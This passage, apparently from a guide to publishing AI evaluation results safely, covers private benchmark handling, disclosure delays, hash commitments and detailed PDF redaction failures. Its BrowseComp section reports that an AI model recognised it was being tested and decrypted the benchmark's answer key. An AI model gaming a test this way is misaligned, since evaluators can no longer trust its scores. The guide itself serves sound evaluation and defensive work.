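SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology test that OpenAI used on o3, has tried several arrangements for sharing its questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on 350 SecureBio questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, none of which had been made public. The average human score was 40%, and every model in the comparison beat it. Although the questions were private, OpenAI took precautions against cheating when the models could browse the web. It blocked a list of websites, used a classifier to flag transcripts for possible cheating, and had people review every flagged one.

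By 2026 SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test had dated releases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model released in November, gives results on the July 24 release. It specifies that the model answered only the 107 of 279 questions that don't need images, so its score is not a score on the whole test. It also reports results on all 100 questions in the July 9 release of a newer test about pathogens that biosecurity experts had selected for their potential use in weapons. Dates and counts like these reveal nothing hazardous, and they let readers compare two developers' scores without seeing the questions.

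Test writers can also reduce the harm a leak could do by choosing safer questions. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods that could be used for good or bad purposes but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A leak would ruin it as a test, but that would be much less harmful than a leak of working instructions.

In July 2026 SecureBio published *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with public scores and restricted questions. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, which test whether a model refuses the right requests. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks and answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology or common knowledge about risky topics. Of the 398, 149 concern research that verified scientists may have good reason to ask about, and 249 concern the narrow set of topics that could contribute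 to a catastrophe. Marshall and colleagues offer the prompts to AI developers for testing before release, but outside biosecurity researchers need additional in-depth vetting to obtain the 249. A public tracker shows how often leading models refuse and how often they answer.

A refusal test needs no answer key, so there is less hazardous material to leak. The dangerous text appears only when a model answers a question it should have refused. A developer that runs such a test therefore ends up with a hazardous file even if it started with a fairly mild one, and should restrict the replies more tightly than the questions.

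Each time an evaluator runs private questions on a model hosted by another company, that company's servers receive the questions and may store them. Larkmoor can run Quillfeather's hundred hazardous questions on Heron without this problem, because it hosts Heron itself. To compare Heron with a competitor's model, it needs a written promise that the competitor will neither keep the questions nor train on them. It should also replace some of the questions periodically, since it can never be certain that the competitor honored the promise.

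### Encryption and the BrowseComp answers

Some publishers put a whole test online in encrypted form so that researchers can run it while readable answers stay out of search engines and training data. An episode in early 2026 showed that this gives little protection against a capable AI agent.

BrowseComp is OpenAI's test of how well AI agents find obscure facts on the web. OpenAI published its 1,266 harmless questions and their answers in encrypted form, and also published what was needed to decrypt them so that other laboratories could use the test. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports that when Anthropic ran the test on Claude Opus 4.6, the model autonomously detected that it was being evaluated, identified the test, and decrypted the answer key.

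The effect on the scores was small. On March 6, 2026, after improving its methods for detecting cheating, Anthropic marked three more of the model's answers as wrong, which lowered its best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a multi-agent version of the test, the new methods flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions, and the agents got eight right, so that score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic calls all of these "unintended solutions", a term that would also cover answers that had leaked onto the web in readable form, so the decryption may account for only a few of them.

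For publishers, how the protection failed matters more than the size of the correction. Encrypting a file but leaving the key nearby keeps out search engines and careless scrapers, because they don't try to decrypt it. An agent with a web browser and the ability to run code can decrypt the file while looking for the answer, without anybody telling it to.

This may still be a reasonable tradeoff for a harmless test, since the worst outcome is a spoiled score, and Anthropic found and corrected its own. Hazardous answers need much stricter handling. The key should be long and random, and the publisher should send it only to named people, by a different route from the file. The encrypted file should also stay off the public web, because anyone who downloads it can keep trying keys for years, and changing the password on the original does not affect the copies. These precautions amount to managed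 access with encryption added.

Testers who let models browse the web keep a blocklist of sites where the test's answers have leaked, to stop models from finding them. Anthropic published its blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test, in an appendix to its system card. This helps others repeat its work and does no harm, but publishing the blocklist for a hazardous test would direct readers to the leaked answers.

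### Waiting before release

Delaying publication works when somebody will use the time to fix the problem. Computer security researchers have long delayed disclosure for this reason, and Microsoft's team did the same in its DNA-screening work. Publishers of AI evaluations can delay reporting software flaws that a model found during testing, and sometimes weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

The largest current example is from Anthropic, which announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that fewer than 1% of its potential findings had been fully patched. Publishing the details would have helped attackers. The researchers promised to reveal the flaws mentioned in their post once disclosure was complete,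 and no later than 135 days after reporting each one to the software's maintainers.

Such a deadline stops secrecy from becoming permanent by default, but fixes are slow. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about one in eight. It adds that people may not have installed the patches that exist. Waiting to report flaws is also risky. Among the flaws Anthropic had revealed, the security company VulnCheck found 18 that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Someone else had presumably found those flaws first, and an attacker could have done so too.

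A delay should therefore end on a set date or after a specific event, such as a fix reaching users or the developer retiring the model. If Larkmoor wants to publish the wording that got past Heron's refusals, it can wait until its filters catch that wording. It should also warn other developers, because wording that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. A working procedure for a weapon stays dangerous however long Larkmoor waits, so Larkmoor should put transcripts that contain one under managed access or keep them private.

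### Proving what was withheld

When a publisher delays or withholds material, readers have to trust that it exists and matches the publisher's description. A hash commitment can resolve part of this uncertainty without revealing the material.

A hash function turns text of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can work backward from the code to the text or find two texts with the same code. A publisher can therefore publish the code for a secret document, and when it later releases the document, anyone can run the function on it and check that the codes match. The first property keeps the document secret in the meantime. The second, called collision resistance, stops the publisher from preparing two versions with the same code and choosing between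 them later.

Carlini and colleagues discussed some flaws and attack programs without giving details, and published hashes of the documents that describe them. They used SHA-3, a standard hash function, and promised to replace each hash with a link to its document. They acknowledged that the files "could be empty", so a hash proves little until the document is published and matches it.

Anthropic then turned the idea into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by November 2. Each entry starts as a code and a date. Once Anthropic has sent its report to the maintainer, the entry also shows the discovery date and severity ratings. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the type of flaw, and readers can download the original record and check it against the code. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) specifies the exact form of that record, including the order of the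 fields and the absence of spaces between them. A stray space would change the code and make it look as if an honest publisher had altered the record.

The protection breaks down if the secret text is easy to guess. An attacker does not have to reverse the function. He can write down every text that the document might plausibly be, compute the code for each, and look for a match. If there are a million candidates, a computer that tries a billion a second gets through all of them in

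1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.001 seconds,

or a millisecond. Larkmoor might like to commit to Heron's score of 58 on the hazardous set, to prove later that it had not changed the figure. There are only 101 possible scores from 0 to 100, so anyone could recover it at once. Moss's name would last about as long as it takes to hash a list of the world's laboratories.

The fix is to add a secret random value to the text before computing the code, and to publish that value with the text later. An attacker who guesses the score correctly would also have to find the random value to confirm it. A value of 128 random bits has 2^128 possibilities, and trying them all at a billion a second would take roughly 10^22 years. The value has to come from a proper random generator, because an attacker could guess a date or a project name.

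The ledger fields that Anthropic lists include no random value. Most entries probably don't need one, because each record contains a written description, technical details and steps for reproducing the flaw, and an attacker would have to guess every word. But Anthropic records unknown fields as blank, so a sparse entry would be easier to guess than a full one. Adding a random value takes almost no effort, and a publisher that always adds one never has to judge whether a text is long enough to be hard to guess.

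A matching code proves only that the publisher had the text by the time the code became public. Anthropic warns that the commitment dates in its ledger come from its own records and may be earlier than the day it computed the code or first listed it. Readers who care about the date should rely on a copy that somebody else saved. A publisher can easily provide one by sending the code to an outside archive on the day it makes the commitment.

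A company could also cheat by committing to ten contradictory forecasts about its model and revealing only the one that came true. The mathematics of commitments cannot prevent this, but Anthropic's rule that codes never leave the ledger helps. Anthropic marks withdrawn entries and keeps their codes and dates, so readers can count the commitments it never opened.

For an evaluation report, the restricted annex is the most useful thing to commit to. Larkmoor can print the code in its public report and give the government institute the annex and the random value. The institute can then confirm that it holds the version the public report refers to, and Larkmoor cannot substitute a milder one unnoticed after something goes wrong. Larkmoor also has to store the exact file and the random value safely. If it loses the value, or saves the annex in a slightly different format and discards the original,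 it will be unable to prove that its annex is the one it committed to.

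## Removing text from a PDF so that it is gone

Larkmoor will publish its report as a PDF. Earlier drafts included Heron's score on the hazardous set, the elicitation prompt and Moss's name, and the published file must not contain any of them. Covering them with black boxes would leave all three in the file because of how a PDF stores a page.

### Drawing commands

A screenshot is a grid of pixels, and each pixel has a number for its colour. Anyone who paints part of the grid black overwrites the old numbers, so nothing remains underneath. Most PDF pages contain drawing commands instead, and the reader's software carries them out in order every time it displays the page. These commands draw a line from a cake recipe and then a black box over the secret ingredient:

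```
BT  /F1 12 Tf  72 700 Td  (Secret ingredient: cardamom) Tj  ET
0 g  168 697 60 13 re  f
```

The top line sets a 12-point font, moves to a position measured from the bottom left corner of the page, and draws the words in brackets. The bottom line sets the colour to black, defines a rectangle by its corner, width and height, and fills it. Copying uses only the text command, so the hidden word still appears when a reader pastes the line.

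The software that writes real PDFs usually compresses the commands and often replaces letters with numeric codes, adding a table to translate them back. Neither step protects the text, because every PDF reader reverses both automatically.

A PDF stores its commands, pictures and fonts as numbered objects. A cross-reference table lists where each object starts, according to the US National Security Agency's *Hidden Data and Metadata in Adobe PDF Files* (2008). An object missing from that table can stay in the file without appearing on the page. Withheld material can therefore remain in a PDF, either covered by something else or no longer listed in the table.

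### Live text under a box

In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, a former chairman of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, responded to the special counsel's claim that Manafort had lied to prosecutors. They put black bars over several passages of the filing. Columbia Journalism Review's *Thank you to everyone who can't redact documents properly* (2019) describes how the *Guardian* reporter Jon Swaine copied some of the covered text and could read it when he pasted it into a new document. A properly redacted version soon replaced the filing in the court database, but Reuters reported that journalists had already posted uncensored copies on Twitter.

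Accounts of the exact mistake differ. The Eclectic Light Company's *PDF without Adobe* (2019) says somebody drew boxes over the text with PDFium, an open-source tool with no true redaction function. *When Redactions Don't Redact*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, attributes the mistake to Adobe Acrobat's highlighter with the colour set to black. The difference matters little for avoiding the mistake, since both methods add a dark shape and leave the text command unchanged.

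Covering words in a word processor before saving the file as a PDF doesn't remove them. *Avoid Super-Embarrassing Redaction Failures*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a document that a lawyer had redacted with black highlighter in Google Docs and then saved as a PDF. Three keystrokes, to select everything, copy it and paste it without formatting, brought the text back.

The lawyers for the drug company Indivior made much the same mistake in 2019. The US government had charged Indivior over its marketing of an opioid addiction treatment, and the lawyers filed a brief alleging misconduct before the grand jury, whose proceedings are secret under unusually strict rules. They applied the black boxes in Microsoft Word and printed the result to Adobe Acrobat. A reporter copied the hidden text and wrote a story about it.

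The magistrate judge, Pamela Meade Sargent, ordered the lawyers to explain why the court should not sanction them and how they would prevent a repeat. D'Ambra and Medeiros (2020), in *The Consequences of Documents That Are Incorrectly [Redacted]*, report that the lawyers took full responsibility and admitted that they had not used software their firm owned that was designed to avoid this problem. D'Ambra and Medeiros also list penalties from other cases in which lawyers failed to redact at all. In one, the court ordered a payment of $900 for five years of credit monitoring after a lawyer filed the opposing party's Social Security number.

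### How often it happens

The best count of these failures dates from 2011, when the researcher Timothy Lee searched 1.8 million documents from PACER, the online system for US federal court records, and published the results in *Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures in PACER* on Freedom to Tinker. Lee's software recognised redaction boxes by their colour, shape and drawing commands, and found them in about 2,000 documents. It then checked for text under the boxes and flagged a few hundred documents. Lee examined these by hand and found that 194 were real failures.

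That is roughly one in ten of the documents with boxes. The true rate may be higher, because the software could not detect failures in scanned documents without a text layer. Lee warned that the collection was not a random sample of PACER, which then held about 500 million documents. He still thought it safe to say that PACER contained thousands of failures, and probably tens of thousands.

About 130 of the 194 failures came from commercial litigation, where companies were trying to hide things like sales figures and product information. That share is surprisingly large, since only 419 of the 6,208 redacted documents sorted in Lee's companion post, *What Gets Redacted in Pacer?* (Princeton CITP, 2011), concealed trade secrets, while 4,315 concealed Social Security numbers. The share is probably so large because people usually hide a Social Security number by typing Xs in place of the digits,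 which deletes them, while a company with a paragraph or table to hide tends to draw a box over it. An evaluation report is much more like the company's filing, with paragraphs and tables to hide.

A more recent scan gives a much higher figure. The foimonkey blog post *Detecting failed black box redaction in PDFs* describes a detector built in response to British public authorities exposing personal data in their answers to freedom-of-information requests. The detector finds dark rectangles and extracts any text stored beneath them, then renders that patch of the page as an image and runs text recognition on it. It flags the file if the extracted text contains words that the image does not show. Of 60,000 PDFs from various sources, 2.9% (about 1,700 files) had hidden text behind black boxes.

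The 194 failures are about 0.01% of all 1.8 million documents in Lee's collection. The gap between the two figures is probably due more to the kinds of files than to any change in people's habits, since most court filings contain nothing to redact. Lee's one-in-ten figure is more useful to a publisher who has already decided to cover text with a box.

Free Law Project, a nonprofit that collects court records, maintains X-Ray, a free tool for the same job, described in *X-Ray Bad Redaction Detector*. It has run X-Ray on millions of PDFs, but the description gives no count of the failures. X-Ray detects only rectangles on top of text, which the project calls the most common kind of bad redaction. A clean result therefore rules out the Manafort mistake but few of the mistakes described below.

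### The Epstein files

In December 2025 the US Justice Department released a large batch of documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, as a new law required. Within days, news sites and social media users said they could recover the redacted text. This was true of some of the department's documents, but not of the new batch.

*A case study in PDF forensics* (Wyatt, 2025) examines the 4,085 PDFs released on December 19. Peter Wyatt of the PDF Association, the industry body for the format, searched them all and took a small random sample apart by hand. In the sample, the department had put the black boxes into the pixels of the page images, so there was nothing beneath them. Wyatt traced several of the reports of recoverable text to court exhibits that the department had published earlier, in which black boxes merely covered text that was still in the file. Pages from the December release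 are easy to identify because each carries a serial number beginning with "EFTA".

A self-published analysis, *Defective Redactions in DOJ Court Filing Archive* (2026), covers the badly masked files. Its summary says about 12,000 documents were affected, but that is roughly the number of court filings within its scope. Its catalogue of recoverable text covers 56 documents. The analysis reports that the Justice Department had replaced the files with image versions by late February 2026, and that the Internet Archive still holds the originals. Manafort's lawyers had the same problem on a smaller scale. Replacing a defective file after publication does not remove copies that people have already saved.

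### Recognised text behind a scan

Scanned documents can also contain a text layer. Optical character recognition (OCR) software identifies the words in a scanned page and adds them over the image as invisible text, so that people can search and copy them. If someone runs OCR and then blackens part of the image, the invisible text remains. The page looks the same as a properly redacted one because the black is part of the image.

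The court filings seem to include scans that still hold the redacted words in a separate text layer. The analysis used two detection methods, one based on how dark the page looks and the other on the commands that draw rectangles. The darkness method flagged 195 pages that the other missed, which the analysis attributes to scans whose black bars are part of the picture. Any words that software can extract from under such a bar must come from a separate text layer.

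Blacking out text in the page image before running OCR keeps it out of the PDF's text layer. In the December release, Wyatt could extract only garbled OCR text and the serial numbers from a document shown in the press.

### Outlines and pictures under a mask

Some software draws letters as shapes, so the file contains curves that trace the digits of "58" instead of a command to write "58" in a given font. Designers convert text to outlines so that a page looks the same on every machine, and charting tools often do it too. Covering outlined text with a rectangle is more dangerous than covering ordinary text, because selecting and copying, the test most people know, gives nothing even though the shapes are still in the file. Anyone who deletes the rectangle can read them.

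Suppose Larkmoor's report has a bar chart of Heron's five scores, and somebody draws a black box over the bar for the hazardous set. The bar is itself a rectangle, and the command that draws it includes its height. If the axis runs from 0 to 100 over 200 points and the hidden bar is 116 points tall, the score is

116 ÷ 200 × 100 = 58.

Lee's study came with a script that removes redaction rectangles from a PDF to show what is underneath. This takes more effort than copying and pasting the text, but it also reveals outlines and pictures.

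Covering an image with a black box also leaves the original image in the PDF. *Beware of incomplete PDF redactions* describes how a reviewer checking legal documents before publication dragged the cursor over the black boxes and noticed that they did not behave like part of the page. The reviewer adapted a short script that extracts every image from a PDF and recovered the original pages, with signatures and addresses visible. The sender had placed a transparent layer with a black rectangle over the scan and believed that was enough.

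Shrinking an image doesn't remove its detail either. The NSA's 2008 guide warns that a PDF may display a high-resolution image in a small space and still store it at full resolution. A transcript thumbnail that is unreadable on the page could be legible once someone extracts it.

### Marks nobody applied and pages only cropped

Proper redaction tools work in two steps. The user first marks the passages to remove, which the tool outlines, and the tool deletes them only when the user applies the marks. NSA's *Redaction of PDF Files Using Adobe Acrobat Professional X* notes that Acrobat turns a marked area black when the cursor passes over it, to preview the final copy. Someone who saves at that point has a document that looks redacted under the cursor but still contains all the marked content.

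In March 2009 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) posted a notice seeking contractors to screen passengers at Montana airports, and attached a badly redacted copy of its screening manual. The manual stayed online until December 6, when the agency removed it after an employee raised the alarm (Government Executive's *Inspector general faults TSA's internal controls* (2010)). The DHS OIG report on the incident uses separate terms for a "visually redacted" copy and a "redacted" one. An organisation has good reason to keep a visually redacted copy, so that reviewers can see what will disappear, but that copy needs a different name and folder from the one that goes out. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, advises against using solid black to show colleagues what to redact, because somebody may mistake the marked copy for the final one (ICO's *How do we avoid an accidental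 breach when redacting information?* (2025)).

Cropping a PDF page usually hides text without removing it. A page has a full size and, optionally, a crop box, which tells the viewer which part to display. Most cropping tools change only the box. *Going Through Snowden Documents, Part 9*, published by the website Libroot in October 2026, describes a file that the news site The Intercept had published in January 2018. The file contained minutes of a meeting at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, from the archive leaked by Edward Snowden. Somebody had cropped one of its seven pages to show only an extract. Common PDF tools can undo the crop and reveal the full page, including the names of intelligence staff, which Libroot blacked out before showing the page. The file had been public for more than eight years by then, and a search for black boxes would not have flagged it.

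### Earlier saves, bookmarks and attachments

Many programs save changes to a PDF by adding them to the end of the file, which is called an incremental update. The new section contains replacements for the changed objects and a new cross-reference table. PDF software reads the file from the end, so it displays the latest version, but the older objects remain in the file.

Another instalment of The Eclectic Light Company's *PDF without Adobe* tested three ordinary editing tools on a page with one paragraph. When the tester deleted the paragraph as an ordinary edit, PDF Expert and Adobe Acrobat kept the old text in full and added an amended page without it. Only PDFpenPro rewrote the original. Deleted comments survived in plain text in all three. When the tester used the programs' dedicated redaction tools instead, the text appeared to be gone in every case. Saving under a new name or "flattening"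 the file should also clear the old content, but none of the programs suggested doing so after a simple deletion.

The Justice Department's files also contain incremental updates. In the files Wyatt examined, the department had used these updates to stamp serial numbers on the pages after redaction. This is harmless because the earlier version no longer contained the redacted text. Wyatt also found a leftover record of the processing time and the name of the software, in a place where ordinary PDF software does not look. Nothing in the record was sensitive, but it had got through a process designed for sensitive files, and a leftover comment from a draft could get through the same way.

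A PDF can also hold copies of its text outside the pages. Bookmarks, the clickable outline beside the page, usually repeat the section headings. If Larkmoor had a heading that named Moss, and somebody redacted it only on the page, the name could remain in the outline. According to the NSA's 2008 guide, an embedded search index may also retain words from earlier versions. Some conversion software can attach the entire original Word document to the PDF. This setting is off by default in the version the NSA tested, and a publisher should make sure it stays off.

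### Traces in the font table

Redaction can leave traces that are very hard to anticipate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *An Examination of the Redaction Functionality of Adobe Acrobat Pro DC 2017* (first published in 2018) describes tests on five PDFs of the same document, each made with a different program. The testers redacted two lines of each PDF in Acrobat, then searched the results with forensic tools. They recovered nothing from the PDFs made with Acrobat, Acrobat Distiller and Microsoft Word, and Acrobat also passed their tests on pictures, forms and earlier edits. In the PDFs made with LibreOffice Writer and CutePDF, the redacted text was gone from the page, but the testers could still recover a complete password from the table that translates character codes into letters.

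LibreOffice and CutePDF list characters in that table in the order in which they first appear in the document. Take a document that consists of the line "Heron scored 58". The table would list

H, e, r, o, n, space, s, c, d, 5, 8

because the second o, r, e and space are already on the list. If somebody then redacts the number in Acrobat, the table still ends in 5 and 8, and no 5 or 8 appears on the page. Passwords are especially exposed because they contain unusual characters. A number deep in a long report is safer, because earlier pages will already have used most of the digits. Each font has its own table, though, so a number in a font that appears only in one chart may still be easy to recover.

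Acrobat's function for removing hidden information did not clear the table either. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore advised people to check the file's "PDF Producer" field before relying on Acrobat, and to treat an empty field as a warning. The tests covered 2017 software, and newer versions may behave differently. A publisher who deletes the number before making the PDF avoids the problem in any version, because the software never receives the digits and so can't list them.

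### Delete first, then export

The NSA reached the same conclusion long before those tests. According to Route Fifty's *NSA urges use of better redaction methods* (2006), a series of embarrassing government leaks, including a badly masked Pentagon report on American soldiers killing an Italian agent in Iraq, prompted its guidance. NSA's *Redacting with Confidence* (2005) sums up the rule as "Deletion not Redaction". Lee, who studied redaction failures six years later, called the NSA's method the safest approach.

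The programs in the NSA's instructions are out of date, but the order of the steps isn't. For Larkmoor it would go like this:

1. Save a copy of the source document under a name that gives nothing away, and work only on the copy.
2. Replace each withheld passage with a label, such as "[removed: elicitation method]". Do the same in captions, headers, footnotes, headings and the table of contents. Delete charts and pictures and put a plain box in their place, or insert new ones made from the publishable numbers.
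3. Turn off tracked changes and delete all comments.
4. Copy the contents into a new, blank document one section at a time, and read each section on the way.
5. Check that the export settings will not carry over document properties or comments, or attach the source file. Then export a new PDF.
6. Read the PDF from start to finish.

Copying the text into a blank document leaves behind most of what the old one accumulated and makes somebody look at every page. A LaTeX author can get a similar effect by deleting the sensitive passages and compiling in an empty folder. This takes more than one run, because LaTeX builds the table of contents from a file written during the previous run. An author who renames a sensitive heading and compiles only once in the old folder will publish the old heading in the table of contents.

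Larkmoor should replace each removed passage with a label of one fixed length, whether the passage is a sentence or the whole elicitation prompt. The NSA instead suggests using the same amount of filler, such as a run of Xs, to keep the layout from shifting, but readers can then tell roughly how long the missing passage was. A fixed-length label reveals much less, though the page breaks will need some work.

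### When only the PDF is left

When nobody has the source document, or a partner has sent only a PDF, the publisher needs a real redaction tool. The NSA's instructions for Acrobat X are to work on a copy, mark the passages, apply the marks, run "Sanitize Document", and save the result under a new name. Sanitizing removes attachments, bookmarks, search indexes, hidden layers, comments and data from earlier saves. The NSA recommends it over "Remove Hidden Information", which gives less assurance because it lets the user choose what to keep. Adobe's *Redact sensitive content in Acrobat Pro*, updated in August 2026, gives the same order but makes sanitizing optional.

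A publisher who is unsure about the tool or where the PDF came from can also rasterise the pages, which means turning each one into an image. The boxes then become part of the image. If the publisher builds a new file from the images instead of inserting them into the old one, this also removes text layers, outlines, font tables and old saves. The ICO suggests converting the redacted PDF to a simple image format such as BMP and back again.

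Rasterising is the most thorough method but the least convenient for readers. Lee advised against printing, blackening and rescanning because nobody can copy the permitted text from the result. The Volokh Conspiracy considers that method the most reliable, but notes that many courts require searchable files. Image pages also take up more space. One of the Justice Department's court filings grew from 795 kilobytes to 7.8 megabytes when the department replaced it. Wyatt adds that the department's files lack the tags that accessibility standards require, so they work poorly with screen readers.

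Running OCR on the blackened page images restores search and copying, with some errors. These are tolerable in a two-page letter, but a misread digit is a serious problem in a report with dozens of tables, where readers want to copy the numbers into a spreadsheet. Larkmoor has the source document, so it has no reason to give its readers OCR text.

### Blurred and cropped screenshots

Evaluation reports often include screenshots of transcripts or of the software that testers used, and people tend to blur or pixelate the parts they want to hide. The ICO warns that this may be reversible. Pixelating divides the picture into blocks and gives every pixel in a block the block's average colour. Much of the detail disappears, but the same text in the same position always gives the same averages. An attacker can type a guess in the same font, pixelate it and compare the results. The same attack works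 on a hash of a short text, but the remedy used there, adding a secret random value, isn't available for a picture.

Suppose a screenshot includes the score 58 in a simple screen font that draws each digit on a grid three pixels wide and five tall. A 5 has 11 dark pixels out of 15 and an 8 has 13. Somebody pixelates the score so heavily that each digit turns into a single grey square. The squares are

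11 ÷ 15 = 73% dark and 13 ÷ 15 = 87% dark.

In the usual design of such a font, 8 is the only digit with 13 dark pixels, while 2, 3 and 5 all have 11, so the score must be 28, 38 or 58. If the report also discloses that Heron beat the novices, who scored 31, only 38 and 58 remain. If the blocks are one pixel wide and five tall, 3 and 5 also give different averages, so the attacker can work out the exact score. The same principle applies to larger fonts, though they need more computation. Wyatt considers solid black boxes far more robust than pixelated text.

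The safe way to redact text in a screenshot is to cover it with a solid block in an image editor and export the result as a new PNG or JPEG file. The ICO recommends these formats because they do not keep layers or an edit history. The block should be wider than the text and the same size for every item.

When somebody crops a screenshot in a word processor or slide program, the program often keeps the whole picture and only hides the edges, so the exported PDF may contain the hidden part. Larkmoor's staff should crop in an image editor, save the result as a new file and insert that one. If the screenshot shows only a conversation, they can leave it out and retype the publishable part as text, which readers can search and copy.

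## What the size of a blacked-out gap gives away

Suppose Larkmoor ignores the advice to edit its source document and instead redacts the finished PDF with a tool that really deletes Moss's name from the file. The words on either side of the name do not move, so the gap is exactly as wide as the name was. A reader who knows the font can work out which names would fit.

### Letters of different widths

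A font gives each character a certain amount of horizontal space, called its glyph width. In a typewriter-style font such as Courier, every character has the same width. In most other fonts, an m is much wider than an l.

When a redaction tool deletes a word from a PDF, it usually puts a sideways jump of the same width in its place so that the rest of the line stays put. If somebody deletes the secret ingredient from a cake recipe, the drawing command might end up like this:

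```
[(Secret ingredient: )-4221( and salt)] TJ
```

The number moves the next piece of text to the right by 4,221 thousandths of the font size. In Times New Roman, that is the width of "cardamom". Deleting "cinnamon" would have left a shift of 3,943.

*Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2023), the main study of this leak, lists the widths of the letters in Microsoft's version of Times New Roman, in units of 1/2,048 of the font size. The letters i, j, l and t are each 569 wide, while a, c, e and z are 909. No other letter is as wide as m, at 1,593, so a reader could identify a single deleted m with certainty but couldn't tell a deleted l from an i, j or t. Whole words can also have the same width, as "Martian", "templar", "mineral" and their anagrams all do.

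Now suppose a report states that Heron outscored another model on statistics, and a black box hides the other model's name. The reader guesses that it belongs to one of six well-known families. For Claude, the letters add up to

1366 + 569 + 909 + 1024 + 1024 + 909 = 5801.

This table gives the same sum for the other five. The last column is the width of the name in 12-point type on a page image at 300 pixels per inch.

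| Name | Width in font units | Width in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6143 | 150.0 |
| Claude | 5801 | 141.6 |
| Llama | 5231 | 127.7 |
| Qwen | 4891 | 119.4 |
| Grok | 4210 | 102.8 |
| Kimi | 4210 | 102.8 |

Four of the names have a width of their own, and only Grok and Kimi coincide. If all six are equally likely beforehand, a reader who measures the gap will be certain four times in six and will have to toss a coin the other two times, so the chance of a correct guess is

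(4 + 2 × ½) ÷ 6 = 5/6.

Researchers usually measure such leaks in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and picking one name out of six takes log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. After measuring the gap, the reader still needs one more bit in two of the six cases, an average of 0.33 bits. The width therefore leaks 2.58 − 0.33 = 2.25 bits.

### How Word moves the letters that remain

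PDFs made with Microsoft Word can leak more than the width of the redacted text. Word lays out a document using its own letter widths, which differ slightly from those of the font embedded in the PDF. To compensate, the "Save as PDF" command shifts some letters by tiny amounts. Bland and colleagues spent several months working out the rules for these shifts.

Word works from left to right along each line, keeping a running total of the difference between the two sets of widths. When the total passes three thousandths of the font size, Word writes a small shift into the PDF and resets the total to zero. In 12-point type, that threshold is about a hundredth of a millimetre, too small to see. But the total depends on every letter so far, so the shifts after a name depend on its letters.

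Suppose two names have the same width, but one leaves the running total at 2 and the other leaves it at 0. If the next letter adds 2, it brings the total to 4 after the first name, and Word writes a shift there. After the second name, it brings the total to only 2, and Word writes nothing yet. If someone later deletes the name from the PDF with a tool that keeps the other letters in place, this difference remains and could, in principle, reveal whether the name was Grok or Kimi.

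Word 2007 to 2016 follows one version of these rules, and Word 2019 onward follows another. Google Docs adds no shifts when it exports a PDF, so its files leak only the width of the redacted text. Digits in Times New Roman cause no error, so they don't affect the shifts.

### Eleven tools

To find out which tools preserve this information, Bland and colleagues searched Google for redaction software and tested all 11 tools listed on the first five pages of results.

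| What the file still gave away | Tools |
|---|---|
| The full text under the box | PDFzorro, PDFescape Online |
| The exact width and the other letters' shifts | PDFelement, Qoppa PDF Studio, Foxit, Nitro |
| The width, without the original shifts | OpenText Brava, iText pdfSweep |
| The approximate width, in a page image | Rapid Redact, redactpdf.com, Adobe Acrobat |

Brava also revealed the number of deleted characters, because it replaced each one with a space. PDFzorro had a "lock" option that removed the text by turning the page into an image. Acrobat's place in the table is disputed because Adobe told the researchers that Acrobat does not convert pages to images, but their tests indicated that it did. When they delayed saving the file, Acrobat left the exact width and the shifts in the file.

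None of the 11 tools closed the gap left by the redacted text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recovered nothing from Acrobat's redactions of a PDF made with Word, but it did not examine the positions of the letters, so a publisher can't rely on its tests to rule out this leak.

### The simulated redactions

Bland and colleagues then measured how much an attacker could learn. They took lines from 1.9 million *New York Times* articles and typeset them as Word or Google Docs would. In each chosen line, they replaced one word with each candidate from a list, such as all the surnames in the US census file, then deleted the candidate and recorded the positions of the remaining text. An attacker could not distinguish between candidates that left identical positions, so the best strategy was to guess the most common one.

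For names, the researchers took the frequencies from the voter rolls of three US states. On that basis an unknown surname holds 13.1 bits and an unknown full name 19.6. These are the results for 10-point type:

| Font and software | Surname: bits leaked | Surname: correct guess | Full name: bits leaked | Full name: correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, no shifts | 7.8 | 28% | 9.2 | 4% |
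| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% | 13.8 | 20% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2019–2021 | 10.4 | 53% | 13.6 | 19% |
| Calibri, no shifts | 11.4 | 66% | 13.2 | 16% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% | 15.9 | 38% |

In the worst case, the gap left by a deleted full name reveals 15.9 of the name's 19.6 bits of information. The remaining 3.7 bits are equivalent to choosing among about 13 equally likely names, but some names are more common than others, so guessing the most common name that fits succeeds 38% of the time.

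The font mattered about as much as the software. Calibri has more varied letter widths than Times New Roman. A surname in Calibri with no shifts leaked more information than a surname in Times New Roman with Word's shifts. Calibri was the default font in Microsoft Office from 2007, so many documents use it.

Deleted text was easiest to guess when it came from a short list of possibilities. The width of the gap alone was enough to guess a country name in Times New Roman correctly 92% of the time, and the small shifts Microsoft Word makes to character positions raised that to 99%.

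The 81% for surnames is less alarming than it sounds. According to the earlier preprint, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), the positions singled out one surname in only 14% of cases. Most of the other correct guesses apparently came from choosing a common name, which doesn't work when the hidden name is rare.

### Real documents

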